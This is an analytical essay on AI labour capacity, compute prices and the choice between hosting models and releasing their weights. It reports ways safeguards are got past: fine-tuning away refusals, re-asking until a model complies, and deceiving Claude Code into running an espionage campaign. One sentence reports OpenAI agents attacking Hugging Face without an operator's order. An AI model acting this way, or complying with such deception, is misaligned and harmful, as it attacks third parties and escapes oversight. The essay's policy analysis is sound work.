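Older estimates divide the available compute by the compute of a human brain, commonly put at 10^15 FLOP a second. By that method, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would run about 116,000 brains. Epoch rounds this to 100,000 and calls it "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate. Seven million is only about 70 times as large as 100,000. A ratio of 500 would give 50 million, which fits the subtitle's "tens of millions".

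Most of the gap comes from the compute behind each token. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for eight hours, and thinks 240,000 tokens in that time, uses 120 trillion operations per token. GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion, or 200 to 1,200 times fewer. The rest of the gap comes from working hours. The brain-based method allots each worker 24 hours of brain compute a day, although an employee works for only eight. The 116,000 brains, running around the clock, would therefore do the work of about 350,000 employees.

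The brain-based method suits Robin Hanson's ems, which are simulated brains. Applied to a language model, it measures the computation required by a system that nobody runs. But the token method can make the model look more efficient than it is, since a brain also sees, moves and learns while its owner thinks in words. The 500-fold difference therefore reflects both efficiency and work that GPT-5 doesn't do. The estimate of 10^15 is very uncertain.

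### The assumption that matters most

The table shows how much the number of workers changes when only one of Epoch's assumptions moves from one end of its range to the other.

| Assumption | Epoch's range | Highest answer divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total computing power | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents | 1.75 |
| Share of rated speed that the chips reach | 5 to 30% | 6 |
| Weights that GPT-5 uses per token | 50 to 300 billion | 6 |
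| Tokens needed for a day's work | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

The number of tokens needed to do a person's work matters far more than the number of chips, and it is also the easiest thing for OpenAI to change. The company could double its AI workforce either by doubling its chips or by halving the tokens its model needs per task.

In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed made a separate estimate from prices. In METR's tests, $80 of tokens did about as much as 13 hours of human work, or $6 per human hour. Amazon charged twice that for an hour on an H100, so one human hour took half a chip-hour, which makes *h* 0.5 in the entry condition of Hanson's economy. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents would do the work of 2.9 million people on eight-hour shifts, well within Epoch's interval.

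The agreement between the two estimates is less impressive than it seems, because both rest on METR's tests and the half chip-hour figure depends on Amazon charging about $12 per chip-hour. An H100 rented for about $3 an hour in late 2026. At that price, $6 buys two chip-hours, which would cut the workforce to a quarter.

The number of chips has grown a great deal since the 2025 estimate. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), Epoch's November 2026 figures put the largest known AI data centres at a combined 15.8 million H100 equivalents. If 44% of that capacity ran models, and each H100 equivalent still supplied about 15 workers, those sites could supply about 100 million workers. This is a very rough update, because the sites belong to many companies and the newest models may need more compute per task than GPT-5 did.

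### Train once, deploy many

More chips may do better than add workers in proportion. Epoch AI argues that an AI developer gets increasing returns, because it can use extra chips to run more copies and also to train a better model, and every copy then benefits from the training. Its example has four models, with compute in units of 10^26 FLOP:

| Model | Training | Inference | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
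| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies. Model C has the same amount of inference as model A but twice the training, which makes each unit of inference twice as productive. Model D doubles both inference and training, so it uses twice as much compute as model A and produces four times as much output.

The result follows from two assumptions. With the model fixed, doubling inference compute *I* doubles output. And a developer can make up for less training compute *T* with more inference, so that dividing *T* by some number *x* and multiplying *I* by *x^c* leaves output unchanged. Together they imply

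output ∝ *I* × *T^c*.

Doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2^(1+*c*). The fourfold gain needs *c* to equal 1, which means that ten times as much training lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the inference. Developers make such trades when they train a small model for longer so that it costs less to run, or train less and have the model attempt each problem many times. Based on its earlier research, Epoch puts *c* at around 1 "with substantial uncertainty". If *c* is 0.5, doubling both multiplies output by 2.8, and if it is 0.2, by 2.3. Returns still increase in both cases, but a 2.3-fold gain is hard to distinguish from the twofold gain of running twice as many copies.

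Training and inference compute can substitute for each other only within limits, typically over a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch. The argument still holds if the two grow together, because neither then has to replace much of the other. It can't hold indefinitely, since no amount of training will let a model write an original token with less than one operation.

A more serious problem is that some tasks require a minimum level of ability. Epoch's own essay on digital workers says that people can do many tasks that AI models can't do with any amount of inference, whereas the formula implies that enough copies of a poor model can always match a good one. Extra copies of the old model add nothing on those tasks, so a better-trained model is worth far more than the formula suggests.

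Doubling the number of copies also doesn't always double the work done. In a July 2026 report on millions of virtual researchers, part of its research collection *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI concludes that limits on working in parallel could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI takes over AI research. Twice as many contract summaries are easy to produce because each is independent of the others, but a research project has steps that must wait for earlier results. Output also isn't the same as income. Epoch leaves out prices, but four times as many summaries would surely sell for less each.

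Epoch sketches an economy in which the assumptions hold for chip-making, AI builds the chips, nothing wears out and all output goes back into more chips. Each doubling of the chip stock eventually doubles the training compute, and if *c* is 1, the growth rate doubles too. The sketch leaves out real chip factories' need for land, power and machines that take years to build.

### A million fast copies in 2027

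*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a company that automates its own AI research. For that scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the leading company will have about 15 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 and use 6% of them to run AI researchers. Its summary gives about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second, but its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, about 32 times human speed by the same standard.

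Each of Dean's million copies does many people's thinking, so together they equal more than Epoch's 7 million workers. The figures in his table come to 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch estimates for all of OpenAI in 2025. At 240,000 tokens per worker per working day, that is 93 million workers. The figures in his summary would give 240 million.

Dean also shows that running copies faster reduces their total output. On a thousand of the specialised chips he expects by 2027, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. It could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, which would think 30 times as fast but produce 7% as many tokens in total. A company would accept the lower output for work in which each step depends on the last. Dean expects companies to favour speed more in 2028, as additional copies become less useful.

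Dean doesn't expect the company to use more than 6% of its compute for running AI researchers, because they would then lack the compute for their experiments, which take 35%. So chips limit how many researchers are worth running, even if they are superhuman. Dean's figures for 2027 are conditional on the rapid progress in *AI 2027*, and he describes his division of the company's compute as a best guess.

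Shiller's January 2026 estimates for the research organisation Rethink Priorities cover all digital minds, including virtual friends and tutors as well as employees. The median estimate for 2030 based on likely uses is 4.8 million, but the upper end of the range is 2.3 billion. The estimates for 2030 based on compute are 44 million in a moderate scenario and 508 million in an optimistic one. The median based on likely uses rises to about 250 million by 2035.

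The compute figures assume that digital minds get only 0.01% or 0.1% of the world's AI compute, and that running one mind takes as much compute as running Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. If a mind needed as many weights per token as Epoch's upper guess for GPT-5, the same chips would run about a fortieth as many minds. These minds also aren't full-time workers, since social uses dominate Shiller's median forecast and he expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week. White-collar replacements matter mainly in the less likely scenarios with very large numbers of minds.

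Shiller thinks compute is unlikely to be a hard limit and that the number of digital minds will depend mostly on demand, but the market in 2026 did not appear to fit this view.

### How much work the world's chips can do

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI calculated how much Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on Epoch's capabilities index as GPT-5 did in August 2025. The calculation covered the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch calculated how long the chips would need for arithmetic and for moving data, then adjusted the result to match 111 benchmark runs on a closely related model.

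The number of workers depends greatly on how much text the model has to process at once. The last column of the table converts Epoch's result into workers, using the range of 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day for each worker from METR's tests.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary use) | 20 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
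| 25,000 (typical programming agent) | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

The same chips supply 40 times as many workers in the first row as in the last, a larger difference than any in the earlier table. An agent with a long history is more like an employee, but it needs far more memory and computation, so the chips can run fewer of the most useful copies.

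Epoch estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. If those rates continue, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. A shortage would begin in under five months if demand starts at 4 billion and supply at 6 billion, or in more than four years if demand starts at 200 million and supply at 20 billion. For long agent sessions, meeting the high estimate of demand would already have taken eight times as many chips.

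These demand figures are hypothetical. Epoch assumed that each of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used as much as a Meta employee, or as much as the limit Apple reportedly sets for some of its engineers, which is up to $300 a day. The tenfold growth is in tokens processed, at Google and across all providers, by models of unknown size and at changing prices. The study is good evidence that demand is growing faster than supply, but it isn't enough to determine when the shortage begins.

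### Rising rents

Chip rents are better evidence that the shortage had arrived. They rose in 2026, although Hanson's growth model assumes that rents fall as chips age. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

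The rise in GPU rental prices is more certain than their level. In January, an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour and a B200 for just under $5, according to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying $2.74 for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. By November 28, the H100 was at $2.95 and the B200 at $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

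New data centres have not relieved the shortage of computing power. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) describes a third-quarter survey which found that the supply of data-centre power had grown by almost two thirds while the vacancy rate had nearly halved. Sellers have also rationed their capacity. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had scaled back its video generator Sora to free computing power for its main services, and that users of Anthropic's programming agent were reaching usage caps sooner than they expected. In November, an executive at the software company Splunk told Higgins, a reporter for IT Brew, that the industry was still "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained".

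### Cheaper tokens from dearer chips

Yet the average price of a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks what American businesses pay.

The exact size of that drop is uncertain. A separate Ramp page gives an average of 72 cents for April, just after the peak, so the company must calculate the two averages differently. That page also lists prices by model, from 7 cents for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to $2.31 for its older GPT-4o. The average can therefore fall when customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller cuts a price.

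*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and that some companies now steer employees away from the most expensive models by default. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. That shift alone would have only a small effect on the average price. At Ramp's April prices, moving 8% of tokens from Claude Opus to the cheaper Claude Sonnet lowers the average by about 4%.

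Chip rents and token prices can move in opposite directions because a customer buys tokens and a chip's output of tokens isn't fixed:

cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour.

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and produces 2 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $1. If the rent rises to $3, but a smaller model and better software raise output to 6 million tokens an hour, the cost of a million tokens falls to 50 cents. Cheaper tokens make more uses worthwhile, which increases demand for the same chips and keeps the rent high.

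Sellers can also cut prices by giving up some of their profit. Epoch guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for tokens after the cost of serving them, which would leave it room to do so. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, claims that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving the tokens, with lenders covering the difference. Both could be right, since Epoch's guess is about a leading developer and PitchBook's claim is about the cheapest offers. If PitchBook is right, some of the price decline will reverse when the lenders want to be repaid.

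The price war continued into November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 at prices below Anthropic's, as Higgins reported. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, noted that two of Google's Gemini 4 models were due to double in price on December 1, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. Epoch had predicted this kind of split, in which the most capable models become more expensive to use and everyday users move to smaller ones.

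Ramp's figures include some evidence against endless demand. The 1% of firms that spend the most on AI cut their spending per employee by almost 10% in August, though Ramp points out that many engineers take their holidays then. Ramp's data also cover only American businesses. The same data centres serve consumers and foreign customers and train new models, so a dip among Ramp's clients doesn't show that chips were idle.

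### The price of a finished task

An employer comparing a model with a bookkeeper needs to know the price of finished work. The two Gemini 4 models that Willison describes, Carbon and Argon, cost the same per token, but Google says Argon uses fewer tokens per turn, so it should be cheaper for the same job. A new model can also use more tokens because it reasons at greater length, and a 70% increase per task would cancel the 41% fall in Ramp's index.

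On tasks that models can do, tokens cost much less than wages. Epoch AI estimated that a debugging task that takes an engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. In an older set of research-engineering tests cited by caseymilkweed, an eight-hour run by an AI agent cost about $123, compared with $1,855 for the human experts. The agent read 29 million tokens and wrote half a million during the run.

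Such comparisons tend to leave out failed attempts and the time someone spends finding out that they failed. Including both,

cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ success rate.

Suppose an AI model's attempt at a task uses $5 of tokens and succeeds half the time, and an engineer who earns $75 an hour needs ten minutes to check it. Each attempt then costs $17.50, and each success costs $35 on average. A 41% cut in token prices lowers the cost per success to $31. A model that succeeds 80% of the time lowers it to $22 at the original token price. Even if that model's tokens cost twice as much, each success would cost about $28, still less than with the price cut.

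## GPT-3 and LLaMA: selling access or releasing the weights

How much a company can charge for a model's work depends partly on whether anyone else has the weights. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, kept the weights, and sold access through an API. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download them. Whether a company releases the weights also affects what it can do about misuse, which OpenAI gave as one reason for hosting GPT-3.

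### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI had taken a different approach with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. It announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. It then published larger versions in May, August and November 2019. The pauses gave it time to study the risks and benefits of each size, according to its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

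Several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part that year without waiting for OpenAI to release the full model, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but later decided against it.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a Cornell University survey, people had given the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so holding it back had achieved little. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had used the model file to fine-tune GPT-2, which means training it further on a small set of texts, until it wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and two other movements.

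OpenAI could not see what people did with their downloads, so its lack of evidence of misuse is weak reassurance. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too inaccurate to use alone. If such a detector also flagged 5% of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote 1 in 100 posts on a forum, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 by the model and 495 by people. A company that hosts a model can search its own records instead.

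### Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for launching an API instead of publishing GPT-3. One was that sales would pay for its research. Another was that only big companies could afford to run such a large model, so a hosted version would reach more people. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and five H100 chips would be needed just to hold them.

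OpenAI's last reason for selling access was to limit misuse. It argued that nobody could predict what people would do with such a model, and that a company hosting the model can widen or narrow access as it learns more, which it can't do after releasing the weights. It started with a small group of approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it. It promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

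It is hard to tell how much the safety argument mattered, because the arrangement OpenAI considered safest was also the one that earned money. OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020 for use in Microsoft's own products.

Two years of hosting GPT-3 did support the argument about misuse, because OpenAI learned things it might have missed if it had released the weights. It had prepared for political disinformation, and had capped the length of GPT-3's replies to make disinformation harder to produce. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors, many of whom wanted to use GPT-3 for purposes the company hadn't expected, or hadn't expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products.

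The count of hundreds covers only the people OpenAI caught. The company also admitted it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

### LLaMA leaks

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, as four models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those that people had already downloaded.

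According to Meta, the LLaMA version with 13 billion weights did better than GPT-3 on most tests. It takes up 26 gigabytes, so it fits on a single data-centre chip, and hobbyists soon compressed LLaMA models to run on laptops. Less than three years after OpenAI said that only large companies could run such a model, this was no longer true.

Meta's vetting controlled only who received the first copies. If a developer sends a file to 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is 63%. To prevent a leak, the developer would have to be almost certain that every recipient would keep the file private and secure any university computer that held it.

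Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that forbids certain uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) describes such terms as a way to release a model while restricting how people use it. The terms probably influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a spammer who downloads the weights under a false name has little reason to comply.

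### From central access to structured access

The idea of hosting a model for security reasons is older than GPT-2. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues noted that customers could already buy image recognition from a central provider without seeing how the system worked. They asked whether such "central access" could let many people use a capability while making it harder to abuse, and how long this arrangement could last as processing power got cheaper and expertise spread.

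Their report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Miles Brundage, who co-chaired the workshop, later joined OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 updates and the 2022 review of misuse.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) develops a theory of the choice between providing access to a model and releasing its weights. The weights are information that people can copy, and on a suitable computer they are also a tool. A host can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a building's owner can issue a keycard that opens only certain rooms.

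Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information about a model can't limit people to its harmless uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Microsoft published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Some users therefore couldn't get replies, while others found substitute code online and had a fully working chatbot that could still produce offensive text.

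Structured access needs two kinds of control:

- Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want diagnoses. Turning them away is more precise, because the model can still help a medical translator.
- Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. They include security against theft and quotas on queries, which make distillation harder.

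GPT-2 fails this test because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just propaganda, and anyone who had one could retrain it. GPT-3 passes, at least as an early example, because OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, forbade others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

Shevlane also considers controls for models that run on the user's own computer. One method makes a model stop working if anyone changes its weights, and another encrypts the weights so that no one can use them without a secret key. He calls this approach "an uphill struggle", but thinks it may be necessary for products such as self-driving cars, which can't rely on a connection to a server.

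### One misuse under both arrangements

| What the developer wants to do | If it hosts the model | If it has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a customer | It rejects the application or closes the account | It can choose the first recipients, who can pass the file on |
| Filter requests | It checks what goes in and what comes out | It can supply a filter, which the user can delete |
| Keep logs | It can record every request | It sees nothing after the download |
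| Patch a flaw | It changes the model for everyone | It can offer a new version, but the old one still works |
| Withdraw the model | It switches the model off | It can delete only its own copies |

OpenAI (2024) gave an example of this difference when an American government agency asked for views on open weights. Hackers working for several governments had used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI and Microsoft detected them, studied their activity and disrupted their operations.

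Hackers who use a model hosted by OpenAI need accounts, and every request they make passes through the company's servers. Once an investigator connects one account to a known group, the company can read that account's past requests, look for other accounts that behave the same way and close them all. It can also change its filters for every customer the same day.

Now suppose OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights. The hackers download the file once and run it on their own computers, so OpenAI can't close their account or read their requests. A victim's security team may find a well-written phishing email and suspect that a model wrote it. If the team tells OpenAI, the company can train its next model to refuse such requests, but the hackers can keep using the old one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the same comparison in general terms, noting that a host can give every user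 a corrected version, while a release of weights is usually irreversible.

OpenAI had an interest in making hosting look good, and after it closed the hackers' accounts, they could have opened new ones or switched to an open-weight model. They lost GPT-4's advantage over the best model they could run themselves. That advantage was substantial in early 2024, because according to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, no open-weight model matched even GPT-3.5 Turbo until July.

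### How long safeguards last once people have the file

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and published models include that training, but it is easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) which found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove it, and that techniques to prevent such tampering don't yet work well.

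Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals without modifying it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

Hosted models have the same weakness if the host lets customers fine-tune them. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. He concludes that restricting the release of weights does not address the real problem. But as the host, OpenAI could respond to the experiment by inspecting customers' training examples, testing altered models before customers used them, and ending the service if neither check worked. Meta had none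 of these options for the copies of Llama 2 that people already had.

Releasing a model's weights can also make hosted models less secure. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that flaws found in an open model may reveal flaws in closed ones. An attacker can experiment on the downloaded model unobserved, for as long as necessary, and then try whatever worked on a hosted one.

### Stolen weights

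A host has these powers only while nobody else has the file. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five levels of security for weights, according to the attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

1. an amateur
2. a professional hacker who makes a cheap or untargeted attempt
3. a criminal syndicate or an insider
4. a routine operation by a country with leading cyber capabilities
5. a top-priority operation by one of the most capable countries

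RAND thought developers would need help from governments to reach the fifth level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it raised its security to roughly the third level, to keep out criminals and other attackers who don't work for a state. It didn't claim it could stop a government that specifically targeted it.

One of Anthropic's security measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. This works because the weights are much larger than the text that customers receive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If only one megabyte can leave each second, a thief needs almost 12 days to copy the model, and security staff have that long to notice. The same connection could send customers about 250,000 tokens a second. A thief who compresses the file first, or physically removes a disk, avoids much of the delay.

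Theft differs from publication because a thief such as a government may want to keep the file secret. That is better for the public than publication, which would also give criminals access to the model. But secret theft can be worse for the developer, which may keep closing accounts and adjusting filters without knowing that its most dangerous user can run a stolen copy without an account.

### What hosting costs the customers

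The logs that providers use to catch hackers also contain everyone else's requests. A lawyer who sends a client's contract to a hosted model has to trust the provider with it, while a firm that runs an open-weight model can keep the contract on its own computers. Shevlane thinks hosts can monitor use while protecting privacy, but he lists this among the problems that still need work.

A host also decides which businesses customers can build on its model. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, though it would probably have accepted one limited to mathematics questions. In November 2022 OpenAI launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, which became its main product. OpenAI may well have been sincere about the rule, since open-ended chatbots are harder to supervise and its models had improved by the time it launched ChatGPT. But for two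 years the rule also kept customers out of what became the most valuable market for the technology. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that companies might cite misuse when their real concern was competition.

Shevlane answers that somebody other than the developer can make these decisions. Governments could set rules for access, as they do for the sale of alcohol, or an independent body could run a shared platform that hosts many developers' models. He also doubts that publishing weights spreads power as widely as people assume. People who download a model can use it freely, but they gain no say in how others use it. And some tools mostly help people who already have authority, such as AI surveillance software, which employees can't impose on their boss.

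This point is fair for surveillance software but weaker for models that do ordinary work. A bookkeeping firm that can run a good open-weight model no longer has to accept a single seller's price and rules, and it doesn't gain authority over anyone.

Competition from published weights should bring prices closer to *h* × *p*, the running cost in Hanson's entry condition, because anyone with chips can run the model and sell its output without paying for its training. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, at the developers' advertised prices. The gap was much smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $6.12. These figures depend on the models' size and efficiency as well as the sellers' markups, so they don't show how much of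 a hosted model's price is profit.

### A lead of four to seven months

Brundage and colleagues asked how long central access can last, and a finding from Epoch AI now gives a rough answer. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind.

For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This standard is generous, and the lag would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the leading model's.

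The true gap may be even wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize more deliberately for the public ones. The leading companies also don't release everything they have. Among its 2026 results, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture.

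AISI's July study covered only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has few such networks, so it considers this test weaker evidence. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for judging the danger to a well-protected company.

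It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to be catching up on hacking. Epoch's average for 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly less than its figure for 2026. SemiAnalysis's comparisons suggest a much longer lag in the early years. GPT-3.5 Turbo went on sale in March 2023, so its lead lasted 16 months, while DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o after seven. The estimates probably differ largely because they use different tests and different standards for when a model has caught up. Most of the 2026 evidence fits a lag of four to seven months.

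The leading open-weight models in these studies are Chinese, and the lead changes quickly. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026. GLM-5.1 scored 150 on April 7, and Kimi K2.6 scored almost 152 two weeks later, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's hosted model GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 the same week. By July, AISI considered GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and was waiting for Moonshot to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Chinese companies may not be able to keep releasing weights this way, because China has drafted limits on exporting them.

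A single company can't secure this lead by hosting its own model, because the lead also depends on every other developer near the frontier keeping its weights private. If a competitor had published the weights of a model as good as GPT-4, the hackers in the 2024 case would have lost nothing when their accounts closed.

AISI sees the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI proposed that developers give operators of critical infrastructure early access for this purpose, and in 2026 developers gave similar access to selected customers. Four months' notice helps a software company that can fix its products in a few weeks a lot, but it may do almost nothing for a hospital whose equipment is ten years old.

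### The argument that restriction backfires

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting open weights may make the world less safe. If people can't get a capable model through supervised channels, they will get it elsewhere. They may run models on their own computers, turn to providers in countries with weaker rules, or buy smuggled chips. The authorities then know less about what people are doing, without a proportionate drop in risk.

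His concern applies most strongly to poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. Elsewhere, an organisation can send its data to a foreign company or run a small open-weight model on an ordinary server. If governments made open-weight models unavailable, a public hospital there would have to send patients' records abroad or go without AI.

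The evidence that restriction drives people to use AI covertly is less convincing. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden public AI tools. Such tools are often hosted services, so the provider may still have been supervising use that the employer wasn't. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This shows that buyers will evade controls on hardware, but not what people do when a developer declines to publish a model.

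Even if the displacement happens as he describes, the people who move aren't equally dangerous. Suppose a host turns away 1,000 applicants, five of them criminals, and all of them switch to an open-weight model. The host can no longer monitor 995 people who would have done no harm. The five criminals get a model several months behind the one they wanted. If the developer had published its newest weights, the criminals would have been just as hard to monitor and would have had the better model.

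Gomes has a better case when the host is already monitoring the criminals. OpenAI learned about spam for medical products because the spammers were its customers, and a host that refuses too many customers loses this kind of warning. Hosts could respond by admitting more people at lower prices and monitoring them. Gomes expects that subsidised access to monitored services would keep more users where hosts can monitor them. That would answer much of his objection without anyone publishing the newest weights.

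He would prefer open weights with controls built into the chips. The controls would record large jobs and limit unverified ones, so a government could supervise a model's use even after millions of people had downloaded it. This would restore some of the oversight a publisher gives up by releasing the weights, but only on chips that have the controls. The chips already in data centres and laptops can run today's open-weight models without them.

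## The espionage campaign run on rented Claude instances in 2025

A company that hosts its model can close a criminal's account, but only after detecting the misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected customers using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), these customers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and did not name the victims.

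The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and misled it about the purpose of the work. Claude's tasks ranged from mapping the targets' networks to sorting the stolen data. Anthropic estimated from the speed and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. People also chose the targets, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without an operator's order.

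The shorter post applies the 80 to 90% figure to the whole campaign, which overstates the model's share. People also had to write the software that gave the instances their tasks and tracked the results. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called writing this software the hardest part of the operation.

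Klein said the group's targets and infrastructure pointed to China. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He had further evidence he could not disclose. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus", but it appears to rest on Anthropic's account.

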